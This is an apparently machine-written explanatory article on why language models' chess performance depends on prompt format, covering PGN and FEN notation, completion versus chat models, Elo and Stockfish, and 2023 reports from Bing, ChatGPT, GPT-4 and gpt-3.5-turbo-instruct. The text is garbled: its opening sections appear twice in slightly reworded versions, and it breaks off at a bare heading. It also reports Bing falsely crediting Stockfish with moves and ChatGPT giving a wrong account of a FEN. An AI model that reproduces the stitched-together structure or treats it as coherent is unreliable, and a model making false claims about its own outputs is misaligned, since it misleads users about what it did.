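# Uneven capability across prompt formats in language models

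## Formats, chess notation and what counts as a capability

How well a language model does a task can depend a good deal on how the task is presented. Chess is the best-known example. The game has exact rules and a large written record, and almost any question about where the pieces are has one right answer, so failures are easy to see.

Take a game that has only just begun. White has pushed the pawn in front of the king two squares, Black has done the same with the pawn in front of the queen's bishop, and White has brought out a knight. Players write this as 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3. One way to put it to a model is to supply that record as it stands and let the model carry on with the text. If the next thing it writes is d6 or Nc6, it has made an ordinary reply for Black. Another way is to send a chat message to an assistant such as ChatGPT, give the moves and ask what Black should play. Or one can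 give the moves and ask: what stands on f3 now? (A white knight.)

A person who can do the first of these can certainly do the last, and more easily. This inference fails for language models, because a model that continues the record sensibly may still give a wrong answer about f3. Some models in 2023 played reasonable legal moves in one format but answered simple questions about the board incorrectly in another, which makes it unclear how to describe what they can do.

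A *format* is the form in which someone gives a model a task and takes its answer, such as a game record to continue, a chat message, a multiple-choice question or a request to explain. A *format gap* is the difference in one model's performance on the same or closely related content when only the format changes. Continuing the record and answering the chat message both produce a move for Black, so a difference between them is fairly clean evidence that the format matters. The question about f3 is less closely related, since its answer is a fact that a human player needs before choosing a move. If a model continues the record well but gets f3 wrong, the format may be the cause, or choosing a move and reporting a square may be separate skills for a model, even if they aren't for a person.

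### Continuing a text and answering a message

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training uses a vast amount of existing text and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). This objective is not specific to chess. A model learns chess, to the extent that it does, because the training text includes game records, and the next token in the record of a decent game is usually part of a decent move. Carlini (2023) stresses in *Playing chess with large language models* that a model used this way is continuing a text in a likely way rather than playing to win,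 so it may continue a bad or silly game with a bad or silly move.

A *base model* has had only this training. Given a question, it may well write more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, usually along with training that rewards preferred answers, to turn a base model into a *chat model*, which answers messages as an assistant.

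A chat model still predicts tokens. The software around it joins the conversation into one long string, with markers where the user's and assistant's turns begin, and the model continues from the last marker. So when a user pastes 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 into a chat window, the moves appear in what looks like a conversation about chess, whereas in training files they mostly appeared in what looks like a chess database. In *completion*, the text goes in as it is, without turn markers, and the model continues from the last character. If a game record breaks off at O-O, the sign for castling kingside, the model can add -O and turn it into the sign for castling queenside, as happened to Carlini.

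A completion model can be a base model or one trained to follow instructions. OpenAI opened its completion service in June 2020 and a separate chat service in March 2023. Later that year, in a notice to programmers titled *GPT-4 API general availability*, it announced three replacements for its older completion models. Two of them, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were base models. The third, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had been trained to follow instructions but still took free text with no turns. Comparing gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in completion with GPT-4 in chat therefore changes the model as well as the format, so any difference in their results is not strictly a format gap.

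The early comparisons have also become hard to repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for all three completion models, and one in October for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The same position as moves and as a board

Portable Game Notation, or PGN, is the standard text record of a chess game. It goes back to rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which readers of that internet newsgroup drew up so that chess programs could exchange games. A PGN record has a header, with the event, the date, the players and so on, and then the moves:

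```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]

1. e4 c5 2. Nf3
```

A complete record has more header lines and ends with a result, or with an asterisk if the game is unfinished. A record meant for a model to continue has to leave out this final marker.

The moves are in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN). Letters a to h name the columns of the board ("files") from White's left, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows ("ranks") from White's side. A move consists of a letter for the piece, with none for a pawn, and the square where it lands. For example, Nf3 means a knight goes to f3. The notation omits where the piece came from unless two pieces of the same kind could make the move.

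Because of that exception, writing correct SAN sometimes takes knowledge of the whole board. In an example from the 1994 standard, white knights on c3 and g1 can both reach e2, so the two moves are written Nce2 and Nge2. But if the white king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the knight on c3 cannot move without exposing its king. Only the other knight can legally go to e2, so the correct notation is Ne2. A model that repeatedly gets such cases right, in games it has not seen before, is using much more than the look of the last few moves.

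Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, describes a single position in one line. After 2. Nf3 the line is:

```
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The long first field describes the board rank by rank, starting from Black's side. Capitals are white pieces, small letters are black ones, and digits count empty squares. The sixth group, 5N2, describes White's third rank as five empty squares, a white knight and two more empty squares. The knight is therefore on the sixth file, f, and a reader can answer the question about f3 by counting. The short fields that follow give the rest of what the rules require. Black is to move, both sides may still castle in either direction, the last move was not a two-square pawn advance (which matters for the special pawn capture called *en passant*), one half-move has passed since the last pawn move or capture, and the game is at move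 2.

PGN lists the moves played from a starting position that it normally leaves out, so the reader has to rebuild the board by playing them through. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast with FEN, which records a state, while PGN records a process. Working out the current position from the moves is called *state tracking*, and any question about the board that comes with only a PGN record partly tests it.

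The square f3 is an easy test because the last move names it, so a model could answer correctly by copying. A question about g1 is harder. The record does not contain "g1", and the right answer (nothing) follows only from knowing that a knight started there and that the other white knight could not have reached f3. Longer games can be harder still. The sign for castling moves two pieces without naming a square, and an *en passant* capture removes a pawn from a square that the notation for the move does not mention. Different records can also lead to the same arrangement of pieces. The moves 1. Nf3 c5 2. e4 put every piece on the same square as before, though the text is different and the FEN line now ends in e3 0 2.

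FEN also omits the game's history, so it doesn't show whether a position has occurred before, which decides some draws. The missing history may also matter for a model that learned chess mainly from game records, since a bare position is not the kind of text it has practised continuing. Carlini used a public collection of chess puzzles that came only as FEN, and had to trace each puzzle to its original game to give the model a full record. When a study reports that a model "saw the position", it helps to check which notation was used, because FEN removes the need to track the state of the board but requires the model to count characters.

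### Elo, centipawns and Stockfish

Two scales from chess turn up throughout the research. Elo ratings measure the strength of a player from results against other players. If one player's rating is D points above another's, that player's expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. For D = 200 this gives 0.76. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables that FIDE, the international chess federation, actually uses, and in the current tables, which FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024, a lead of 198 to 206 points corresponds to the same 0.76. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning. A player could reach 0.76 by winning 76 games in a hundred and losing the rest, or by winning 52 and drawing 48.

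Only rating differences within one pool of players are meaningful, so a rating from a website and a FIDE rating are not interchangeable. Testers of language models must also decide how to score an illegal move. A tester who counts it as a lost game will get a different rating from one who lets the model try again. A rating that a model earned by continuing PGN records applies to the model in that format, and may be a poor guide to how the same model plays in a chat window.

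The *centipawn* is a finer measure, because it applies to a single position or move. It is one hundredth of a pawn, and an evaluation of +100 traditionally means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. The meaning of the sign varies, because the 1994 standard gives evaluations from the viewpoint of the player to move, while many programs give them from White's. In recent versions of Stockfish, an advantage of 1.0 pawn instead means a 50% chance of winning, whatever pieces are on the board. Researchers often grade a move by how much worse it leaves the player than the best move would have. If the best move would have kept a player at +30 and the move played leaves that player at −70, it lost 100 centipawns.

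In most studies, those evaluations come from Stockfish, a free, open-source chess engine that has won the main computer championships. It searches through very large numbers of possible continuations and uses a small neural network to score the positions it reaches. It is well suited to this because it is far stronger than the players being evaluated, anyone can run it, and it does not learn from text, so it is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes. In tests, version 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Stockfish's evaluations depend on the version and the search depth, so a study that leaves these out is hard to reproduce. Checking whether a move is legal or which piece is on f3 does not require an engine. Any program that implements the rules can answer these questions with certainty, which is not possible for most tests of language models.

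### What "capability" can mean

Consider two hypothetical models. The first gets the question about g1 wrong, but gets it right when asked to write out the whole board after each move before answering. The second fails with that prompt and every other prompt anyone tries, but answers almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two hundred examples of board questions. Can these models track a chess position?

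Whether each model has the capability depends on what "capability" means. If it means what a model does under one particular prompt, both models lack it. If it means what a model does under the best prompt anyone has found, the first model has it. If it means what a model could do after a little training, both have it. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and I suspect this causes a fair share of the arguments about whether language models "really" play chess.

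## Formats, chess notation and what counts as a capability

A language model's performance on a task can depend a good deal on the format of the prompt. Chess is the best-known example. The game has exact rules and a large written record, and almost any question about where the pieces are has one right answer, so failures are easy to see.

Take a game that has only just begun. White has pushed the pawn in front of the king two squares, Black has done the same with the pawn in front of the queen's bishop, and White has brought out a knight. Players write this as 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3. One way to put it to a model is to supply that record as it stands and let the model carry on with the text. If the next thing it writes is d6 or Nc6, it has made an ordinary reply for Black. Another way is to send a chat message to an assistant such as ChatGPT, give the moves and ask what Black should play. Or one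 can give the moves and ask: what stands on f3 now? (A white knight.)

A person who can continue the record of a chess game sensibly can certainly answer a question about the square f3, and would find that easier. A language model that continues the record sensibly may still give a wrong answer about f3. In 2023, some models played reasonable legal moves in one format but got simple questions about the board wrong in another. It is unclear what to say such a model can do.

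A *format* is the form in which someone gives a task to a model and gets an answer from it, such as a game record to continue, a chat message, a multiple-choice question or a request to explain. A *format gap* is the difference in one model's performance on the same or closely related content when only the format changes. Continuing the record and answering the chat message both produce a move for Black, so a difference between them is fairly clear evidence that the format matters. The answer to the question about f3 is instead a fact that a human player needs to choose a move. If a model continues the record well but gets f3 wrong, the format may be the cause, or choosing a move and reporting a square may be separate skills for a model, whether or not they are for a person.

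### Continuing a text and answering a message

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in a vast amount of existing text. Formally, it lowers the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). This objective is not specific to chess. A model learns chess, to the extent it does, because the training text includes game records, and in the record of a decent game the next token is usually part of a decent move. A model used this way continues the text in a likely way and, as Carlini (2023) stresses in *Playing chess with large language models*, is not playing to win. If the game so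 far is silly, the likely next move may be silly too.

A *base model* has had only this training. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers use it, usually along with training that rewards preferred answers, to turn a base model into a *chat model*, which answers messages as an assistant.

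A chat model still predicts tokens. The software around it joins the conversation into one long string, with markers where each user and assistant turn begins, and the model continues from the last marker. So when a user pastes 1. e4 c5 2. Nf3 into a chat window, the moves appear in text that looks like a conversation about chess rather than a file of chess games. In *completion*, there are no turns, and the model continues from the last character of the text it is given. A record that breaks off at O-O, which means castling kingside, can continue with -O, which changes the move to castling queenside, as happened to Carlini.

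Completion services can offer instruction-trained models as well as base models. OpenAI opened its completion service in June 2020 and a separate chat service in March 2023. Later that year, its notice to programmers, *GPT-4 API general availability*, announced three replacements for the older completion models and no plans for any more. Two of them, babbage-002 and davinci-002, were base models. The third, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, had been trained to follow instructions but still took free text with no turns. Anyone who compares gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in completion with GPT-4 in chat has therefore changed both the model and the format, so the difference in results is not strictly a format gap.

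The early comparisons have also become hard to repeat. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for all three completion models, and dates in October for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### The same position as moves and as a board

Portable Game Notation, or PGN, is the standard text record of a chess game. It goes back to rec.games.chess' *Portable Game Notation Specification and Implementation Guide* (1994), which readers of that internet newsgroup drew up so that chess programs could exchange games. A PGN record has a header, with the event, the date, the players and so on, and then the moves:

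```
[White "Player A"]
[Black "Player B"]

1. e4 c5 2. Nf3
```

A complete record has more header lines and ends with a result, or with an asterisk if the game is unfinished. A record for a model to continue has to stop before the result or asterisk.

The moves are in Standard Algebraic Notation, or SAN. Letters a to h name the columns of the board ("files") from White's left, and numbers 1 to 8 name the rows ("ranks") from White's side. A move consists of a letter for the piece, with none for a pawn, and the square where it lands. Nf3 means a knight goes to f3. The notation shows where the piece came from only if two pieces of the same kind could make the move.

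Because of that exception, writing correct SAN sometimes requires knowledge of the whole board. In an example from the 1994 standard, white knights on c3 and g1 can both reach e2, so the two moves are written Nce2 and Nge2. If the white king is on e1, a black bishop is on b4 and d2 is empty, the knight on c3 can't move without exposing its king. Only the other knight can legally go to e2, so the correct notation becomes Ne2. A model that consistently gets such cases right, in games that were not in its training text, is using much more than the look of the last few moves.

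Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN, describes a single position in one line. After 2. Nf3 the line is:

```
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2
```

The long first field describes the board rank by rank, starting from Black's side. Capitals are white pieces, small letters are black ones, and digits count empty squares. The third rank is the sixth group, 5N2: five empty squares, a white knight, and two empty squares. The knight is therefore on the sixth file, f, so the question about f3 can be answered by counting squares. The short fields that follow give most of the other information the rules require. Black is to move, both sides may still castle in either direction, the last move was not a two-square pawn advance (which matters for the special pawn capture called *en passant*), one half-move has passed since the last pawn move or capture, and the game is at move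 2.

PGN lists the moves of a game, usually without the starting position, so the reader has to play them through to reconstruct the board. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes FEN as a record of a state and PGN as a record of a process. Working out the current position from the moves is called *state tracking*, and any question about the board that comes with only a PGN record partly tests it.

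A question about f3 is easy, since the last move names that square and a model could answer correctly by copying. A question about g1 is harder. The record never mentions g1, and working out that the square is empty requires knowing that a knight started there and that White's other knight could not have reached f3. Longer games can be harder still. Castling moves two pieces, but its notation names no square, and the notation for an *en passant* capture leaves out the square of the captured pawn. Different records can also lead to the same arrangement of pieces. The moves 1. Nf3 c5 2. e4 put every piece on the same square as the original moves do, but the FEN line changes to end in e3 0 2.

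FEN loses information too. It leaves out the game's history, so it doesn't show whether a position has occurred before, which decides some draws. A bare position may also be an unfamiliar kind of text for a model that has learned chess mainly from game records. Carlini ran into this with a public collection of chess puzzles that came only as FEN, and had to match the puzzles to their source games to give the model full records. The notation therefore matters when a study gives a model "the position", because with FEN the model doesn't have to track the board from move to move but does have to count characters.

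### Elo, centipawns and Stockfish

Elo ratings measure the strength of a player from results against other players. If one player's rating is D points above another's, that player's expected score is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. For D = 200 this gives 0.76. FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to the tables that FIDE, the international chess federation, actually uses, and in the tables that FIDE (2023) approved for use from March 2024, a lead of 198 to 206 points corresponds to the same 0.76. An expected score is not quite a chance of winning. A player could reach 0.76 by winning 76 games in a hundred and losing the rest, or by winning 52 and drawing 48.

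Chess ratings are meaningful only relative to others in the same pool of players, so a website rating and a FIDE rating are not interchangeable. A language model's rating also depends on whether the tester counts an illegal move as a lost game or lets the model try again. A rating based on continuing PGN records describes the model's play in that format, and may be a poor guide to how the same model plays in a chat window.

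The *centipawn* is a finer measure, because it applies to a single position or move. It is one hundredth of a pawn, and an evaluation of +100 traditionally means an advantage worth about one extra pawn. A positive evaluation favors the player to move under the 1994 standard, but favors White in many programs. In recent versions of Stockfish, the engine that most of this research relies on, an advantage of 1.0 pawn instead means a 50% chance of winning, whatever pieces are on the board. Researchers often grade a move by how many centipawns it loses compared with the best move. If the best move would have kept a player at +30 and the actual move leaves that player at −70, the loss is 100 centipawns.

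Stockfish is a good referee because it is free, open-source and extremely strong, having won the main computer chess championships. It searches through very large numbers of possible continuations and uses a neural network to score the positions it reaches. It did not learn chess from text, so it is unlikely to share a language model's mistakes. It is still improving, and version 19, which the Stockfish team released in 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18 in tests. Its evaluations depend on the version and the search depth, so a study that omits these is hard to reproduce. Simpler questions, such as whether a move is legal or which piece is on f3, don't require an engine. Any program that implements the rules can answer them with certainty, which is not possible for the questions in most tests of language models.

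### What "capability" can mean

Suppose a model gets the question about g1 wrong, but gets it right when asked to write out the whole board after each move before answering. A second model fails with that prompt and every other prompt anyone tries, but answers almost perfectly after fine-tuning on two hundred example board questions. Can these models track a chess position?

If "capability" means what a model does under one particular prompt, neither model has it. If it means what a model does under the best prompt anyone has found, only the first model has it. If it means what a model could do after a little training, both have it. People switch between these meanings without noticing, which probably causes a fair share of the arguments about whether language models "really" play chess.

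*Elicitation* is the use of prompts, examples, tools or extra training to get a model to show an ability it has. A *hidden capability* is an ability that a model shows under some form of elicitation but not under the form an evaluator used. The term does not imply that the model is concealing anything.

There is less agreement on how much elicitation is fair. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering (adjusting a model's internal activations directly) can bring it out, and "absent" if the model needs training to acquire it. By that standard, the second model cannot track the board. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) counts fine-tuning as elicitation because it covers what a motivated bad actor could get out of a model, and such a person would not stop at prompts. Each definition suits its purpose, but training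 can teach a capability as well as reveal one. Two hundred examples are very few from which to learn how every piece moves, so quick success suggests that the model already had most of what it needed. Success after two million examples would not suggest this. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that there is always another way to raise a score, so there is no clear point at which to stop. Outsiders also have fewer models they can fine-tune, because OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from existing customers after 6 January 2027.

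Averaging scores across prompts still requires a decision about which prompts to include. *The Master Key Hypothesis* formally defines a capability as present if E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, meaning that the average score m of model M, over a range of questions q and prompts p, stays clearly above a baseline τ and survives small changes of wording. This is a sensible guard against flukes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) likewise warns against inferring a missing ability from one failed item, since the failure may result from ambiguous wording or from software that misread the answer. But if a model scores 90% in one format and 10% in another, equal weights give 50%, which describes its behaviour in neither format, and moving from a game record to a direct question is more than the small change of wording that the definition covers.

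The evidence on format gaps begins with games that people played with models and questions they asked them in 2023, mostly without controls. Later experiments change only the prompt and keep the chess the same, and benchmarks test both playing and answering questions over many positions. Work on other subjects shows whether the pattern is specific to chess. Some studies bypass the model's answers and use a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a fact, such as which piece is on a square, from the model's internal activations. Training experiments test whether practice on one form of text carries over to another, which it may not, and researchers have also trained chess models to explain their moves. All of this is relevant to measuring an ability that appears in some formats and not in others.

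## Reports from games and questions put to chat models in 2023

People at first treated ChatGPT's chess mostly as a joke. In February 2023 a Reddit user set it against Stockfish, and it made a string of illegal moves and still lost. According to Kotaku's *AI Enters Chess Battle, Cheats, Still Loses Badly* (2023), the user explained that ChatGPT had too little context on the game to track the state of the board. That explanation no longer seemed sufficient a few weeks later, when people began to find prompts with which a chat model played quite well.

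### Bing chat and an unpublished game

Bing chat was the assistant Microsoft had just added to its search engine. Many users called it Sydney, its internal code name. Zack Witten, who posted the first examples on Twitter, gave it the first 14 moves of a chess game and asked it to continue. Bing played both sides to checkmate on move 20. Every move was legal, though some of White's were bad.

Jenner (2023), in *Sydney can play chess and kind of keep track of the board state*, tried a more unusual position from a game Jenner had played years before, which had never been online. Jenner gave Bing the first 25 moves without showing it the board. Bing's continuation began 25... Qc7 26. g5 Nd7 27. Nf5 Re8 and ran to move 30. All the moves were legal and most made sense, with pieces being attacked and then defended or moved away.

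Bing did much worse on direct questions about the same position. It did badly when Jenner asked for the legal moves of Black's knight. When asked for the knight's two best moves, it gave two lines of play. One was reasonable until a blunder on move 29. The other gave the knight away at once and then moved Black's queen through Black's own pawn.

Jenner also asked for the position in FEN. The board part of the answer was:

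```
r4rk1/4bppp/3p1n2/4p3/6PP/2P1PQ2/b7/3K1BNR
```

In a separate chat, Jenner asked for a plain list of the pieces instead. Playing through the 25 moves gives the true position, and these are the squares that at least one of the two answers got wrong:

| Square | True position | FEN answer | Piece list |
|---|---|---|---|
| a8 | empty | black rook | black rook |
| d8 | black queen | empty | black queen |
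| f7, g7, h7 | black pawns | black pawns | empty |
| e4 | white pawn | empty | white pawn |
| h4 | white pawn | white pawn | empty |
| c3 | white pawn | white pawn | empty |
| e3 | white queen | white pawn | white queen |
| f3 | white pawn | white queen | white pawn |
| g3 | white knight | empty | white knight |
| g1 | empty | white knight | empty |

Each of the two answers put 16 of the 21 pieces on the right square, and every piece was placed correctly in at least one of them. The only mistake they shared was a black rook on a8. A rook had started there but moved to a2, where White captured it, and the record gives that move only as Rxa2, without mentioning a8. That mistake looks like a failure to track the board, but the missing pawn on h4 does not, since 25. h4 was the last move in the record and Bing could have copied it.

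Bing's moves fit the true board better than its FEN does. The continuation opens with a move by the black queen, which the FEN left out. White's knight then goes to f5, which it can reach from g3 but not from g1. The notation also fits the true board. If Black had really had a second rook on a8, both rooks could have gone to e8 and the move would have to be written Rfe8, but Bing wrote Re8. This notation is suggestive at most, because Re8 is a very common move and a model that ignored the rule about ambiguous moves would write it too.

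Jenner saw two ways to explain the contrast. Bing might have a decent internal board but be bad at translating it into FEN or into answers to questions. Or it might choose moves by a collection of heuristics that don't depend on a full board. One reader suggested a possible heuristic, which was to take the last square recorded for each type of piece. That would work surprisingly well here, since White's queen is still on e3, its last recorded square. It would not find Black's queen, which had never moved and so was not in the record. But a model could still produce ...Qc7 because it is a standard move in this opening. Jenner guessed that the truth was somewhere in between, with Bing encoding the positions of the pieces in an approximate and messy way. Answers alone could not settle this, and the better evidence comes from models' internal activations.

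Witten's prompt told Bing to use Stockfish, and Bing's replies falsely credited Stockfish with the moves. Bing could consult an index of web pages but could not send a request to a chess program, and Stockfish does not play illegal moves. The instruction still helped. When Jenner asked for the FEN without it, the answers were significantly worse.

### Commentary

Jenner also tried one of the Bing prompts on ChatGPT. It failed completely and made up a different position from early in a game, so Jenner concluded that Bing was much better at chess. A reader called Bucky then tested ChatGPT in more detail and found that it could continue both games sensibly if the prompt asked for moves without commentary. From Jenner's position, it played both sides for 29 half-moves (one half-move is a move by one side), ending in checkmate. Bucky checked the moves against Stockfish and found them very accurate.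 When Bucky let ChatGPT comment on the moves, it wrote nonsense and then made illegal moves.

ChatGPT's FEN was far worse than Bing's. For Jenner's game, it kept giving a position from only 13 moves into the game. When Bucky pointed out that there had been 25 moves, it replied that the FEN was unchanged because nobody had captured anything or moved a pawn since. In fact, the players had made eight captures in moves 14 to 25, and any move changes the FEN.

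GPT-4, released in mid-March, also played better than it explained. In *A chess game against GPT-4*, Harth (2023) played White in an ordinary chat, and GPT-4 explained both sides' moves during the game. Its moves were legal until move 31, when Black was in check and had only one legal move, Kc6. GPT-4 offered Kxc4, Kd5 and Kb6, the last of which would have put the king on a square occupied by Black's own pawn. Its explanations had gone wrong more than ten moves earlier. After move 17, it described the material as balanced when Black was a piece down. After move 20, it described White's knight as pinned to a rook on c1. Harth mistakenly objected that there was no rook on c1. The game record shows one there until move 23, but it was not on the bishop's diagonal, so the knight was not pinned to it.

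Two readers, Caleb Parikh and one who posted as reallyeli, took the position after six moves of the same game and asked GPT-4 to describe all of White's legal moves. It drew the board first, without being asked. The diagram had the letters a to h along the bottom but only seven squares in each row. Black had three bishops, three knights, nine pawns (two of them on the back rank) and no king. Much of the diagram was right, though, with the two white pawns and the bishop on the fourth rank, White's knight on b5, and Black's knights on a6 and f6 all in their correct places. The list of moves was partly right but included a capture that captured nothing. On a second try, GPT-4 skipped the diagram and gave an incomplete list of legal moves. When pressed for the rest, it added some illegal ones. In Harth's game, GPT-4 had made 24 more legal moves from this same position.

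These are single games that people chose to post, but the same pattern appeared on a much larger scale that August. In *Large Language Models on the Chessboard*, Kuo, Hsueh and Tsai (2023) had a GPT-3.5 chat model play 3,200 games against Stockfish in conversation, normally with one move per message. The model won none of them. Fewer than 2% reached a normal end, and most stopped because the model had produced ten illegal moves in a row. In the 1,000 games with the basic prompt, about a quarter of its moves involved at least one illegal attempt. Asking the model not to make illegal moves changed almost nothing. It could nevertheless recite the rules of chess perfectly.

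Asking the model to reason step by step before each move made its play worse. The share of moves with an illegal attempt rose from 26% to 37%, and White's average advantage at move 20 rose from 253 centipawns to 492. The centipawn figures cover only games that lasted 20 moves, which may not be representative, but average game length was nearly the same in both conditions, so the comparison of illegal moves looks sound. Including an English description of the board with every move raised the share of moves with an illegal attempt even more, to 47%.

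Kuo and colleagues blame the reasoning result on false statements about the board, which stay in the conversation and mislead the model later. They also took 50 positions from these games, asked the model for Black's best move and checked the answers by hand. In 39 positions, all the moves the model suggested were among Stockfish's top four, but its analysis of the position was accurate in 16. The quality of the suggestions was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the analysis (the correlation was 0.05), probably because the model usually named a move first and explained it afterwards.

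### The whole game in every message

In an ordinary chess game with a chat model, the moves are scattered through the conversation among other text. Yedidia (2023), in *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, described a prompt that had circulated since the spring and called it the "magic prompt". It tells ChatGPT that it is a grandmaster playing Black, that it should win as quickly as possible, and that it should reply only with its next move. Every message from the user then contains the full record of the game so far.

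Yedidia played six games with GPT-3.5 and published all of them. Four used the prompt. In one, Yedidia played a bizarre opening so that the model could not rely on games it could have memorised, and GPT-3.5 gave checkmate on move 19. It also checkmated the weakest level of Stockfish on the chess site Lichess, on move 22. Against the next level, it was two queens and a rook ahead when it gave an illegal move on move 33, capturing its own queen. Against the third level, it gave an illegal move on move 20, moving a rook through its own pawn. Asking for a new answer did not help in either case. In the two games played as normal conversation, without the prompt, GPT-3.5 could no longer produce a legal move by move 8 in one and move 14 in the other.

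From this, Yedidia estimated that GPT-3.5 with the prompt played at about 1000 Elo and made legal moves for 20 to 30 moves. Unlike many comparisons from that year, this one kept the same model and changed only how the game was presented, so the difference is strictly a format gap, though the evidence for it is thin. Yedidia also took the game with the bizarre opening as proof that GPT-3.5 fully understood the rules. That game is good evidence that the model was not copying stored games, but the rook's move through its own pawn is hard to reconcile with a full understanding of the rules.

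It is also unclear which part of the prompt was responsible for the result. Yedidia guessed that it was the full record, because it resembles the game records in the training text. Kuo and colleagues had tried something similar by adding all the earlier moves to each message. Their games got longer, from an average of about 19 moves to 24, but the share of moves with an illegal attempt rose slightly, to 31%. The record alone may therefore not be enough. However, their messages put the newest move before the record, so the text did not end where a game would naturally continue.

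GPT-4 depended less on the prompt. Yedidia remembered that some months earlier it had played legally only with the prompt, but later found that it could play legally far into a game without it. In one game without the prompt, with conversation throughout, GPT-4 checkmated Yedidia on move 24 but did not recognise the checkmate, even when Yedidia asked what move to play next.

### The completion model

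Grant Slatton, a programmer, had also tried to build a chess bot on GPT-4 in 2023, expecting it to reach about 1000 Elo. Despite long instructions, descriptions of the board and step-by-step reasoning, the bot lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead, and Slatton reported that GPT-4 could not play chess. Witten advised dropping the instructions, descriptions and reasoning, and staying close to a bare list of moves.

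On 18 September, Slatton (2023) reported that OpenAI's new completion model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played chess at around 1800 Elo when prompted with a PGN record made to look like a game between grandmasters. The model beat level 4 of Stockfish on Lichess, lost respectably to level 5 and never attempted an illegal move. Someone else soon ran 150 games against Stockfish and found that 99.7% of about 8,000 moves were legal.

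Carlini connected the model to Lichess, where anyone could play it, and saw no illegal moves in at least a few thousand moves. In a few dozen of Carlini's own games, the model still played well in positions that had never occurred online. GPT-4, in chat, could not finish a game against Carlini without making a few illegal moves.

Carlini then tested whether the moves leading to a position affected the model's play. A program replaced each real game with a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. With these records, the model solved only about half as many chess puzzles. An ordinary chess engine would treat the two versions as the same problem. Carlini suggested two explanations, both of which fit the result. The model might take the absurd moves as a sign of weak players and predict weak moves to match, or the unusual record might confuse its tracking of the board.

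Some evidence supports the idea that the model matches the players' standard of play. When Carlini gave it a game in which White brings the king out on move 2, a well-known joke opening, the model replied with the same terrible move for Black. On a website that ran the model, a reader of Yedidia's post moved White's king across to the edge of the board. Black's king followed it step for step, and White gave checkmate on move 9. Another reader, rated in the 1900s, lost more games than they won against the model in normal play, but found it no stronger than the chat models in a quiet game with an unusual opening.

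Slatton concluded that chat training caused the failure, and that base and instruction-trained models could play when prompted in completion format. That may be right, but the models compared differed in more than format, and the public could not try GPT-4 that way.

### How much weight the reports can bear

The ratings are the weakest part of these reports. Yedidia estimated the third Lichess level of Stockfish at about 1050 and warned that such figures were extremely approximate. Slatton estimated the fourth level at 1700. A single level is unlikely to add 650 points, so the gap between a chat model rated 1000 and a completion model rated 1800 comes partly from inconsistent estimates of Stockfish's strength.

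How the tester treats illegal moves can matter just as much. Hailey Collet, in a comment on Harth's post, described hundreds of automated games in which the model got a fresh prompt with the PGN each turn and forfeited after a few illegal attempts. It finished about one game in 40. When the second and third attempts included a list of legal moves, it finished about one in ten and won half of those. Collet estimated its rating at about 550 Elo counting the forfeits, but judged that it played more like 1300 or 1400 until the late middle game. Another commenter, GoteNoSente, had not had to abandon any games, but gave the model a good deal of help by having it repeat the whole game record every turn, checking the record each time and asking again whenever it was wrong.

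The prompts were not a fair sample, because people shared the ones that worked. People also took prompts tuned on one model and used them unchanged on others. Jenner acknowledged this about the ChatGPT comparison after Bucky's tests. No one outside OpenAI knew how much chess the models had trained on. OpenAI disclosed in a December 2023 paper, quoted by Willison (2024), that GPT-4's training data included PGN games by players rated 1800 or higher.

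None of this much weakens the evidence from the successes. Once copying and outside help are ruled out, a long run of legal moves in a new game is very unlikely to be luck, and a handful of such games is enough to show that the ability exists. Each failure, however, is evidence only about the prompts that somebody tried. One of Jenner's readers asked Bing about the knights left at the end of a ten-move game, and several times Bing answered that there were two and invented squares for them. The reader eventually found a wording that produced the right number and the right square in the few positions they tested, though Bing was still usually wrong about how the other knight had been captured. The reader added that this did not prove Bing couldn't do it, only that they hadn't yet found a way to make it do so.

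## Experiments that change only the form of the chess prompt

A handful of games can show that the prompt matters, but not how much. In 2023 and 2024, a few people ran enough games, or tested enough positions, to measure the effect. The models they used are now obsolete, and some of their comparisons don't isolate the effect of the prompt. The best comparisons keep the model and the chess the same and change only the text around the moves.

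### Game records and chat messages against an engine

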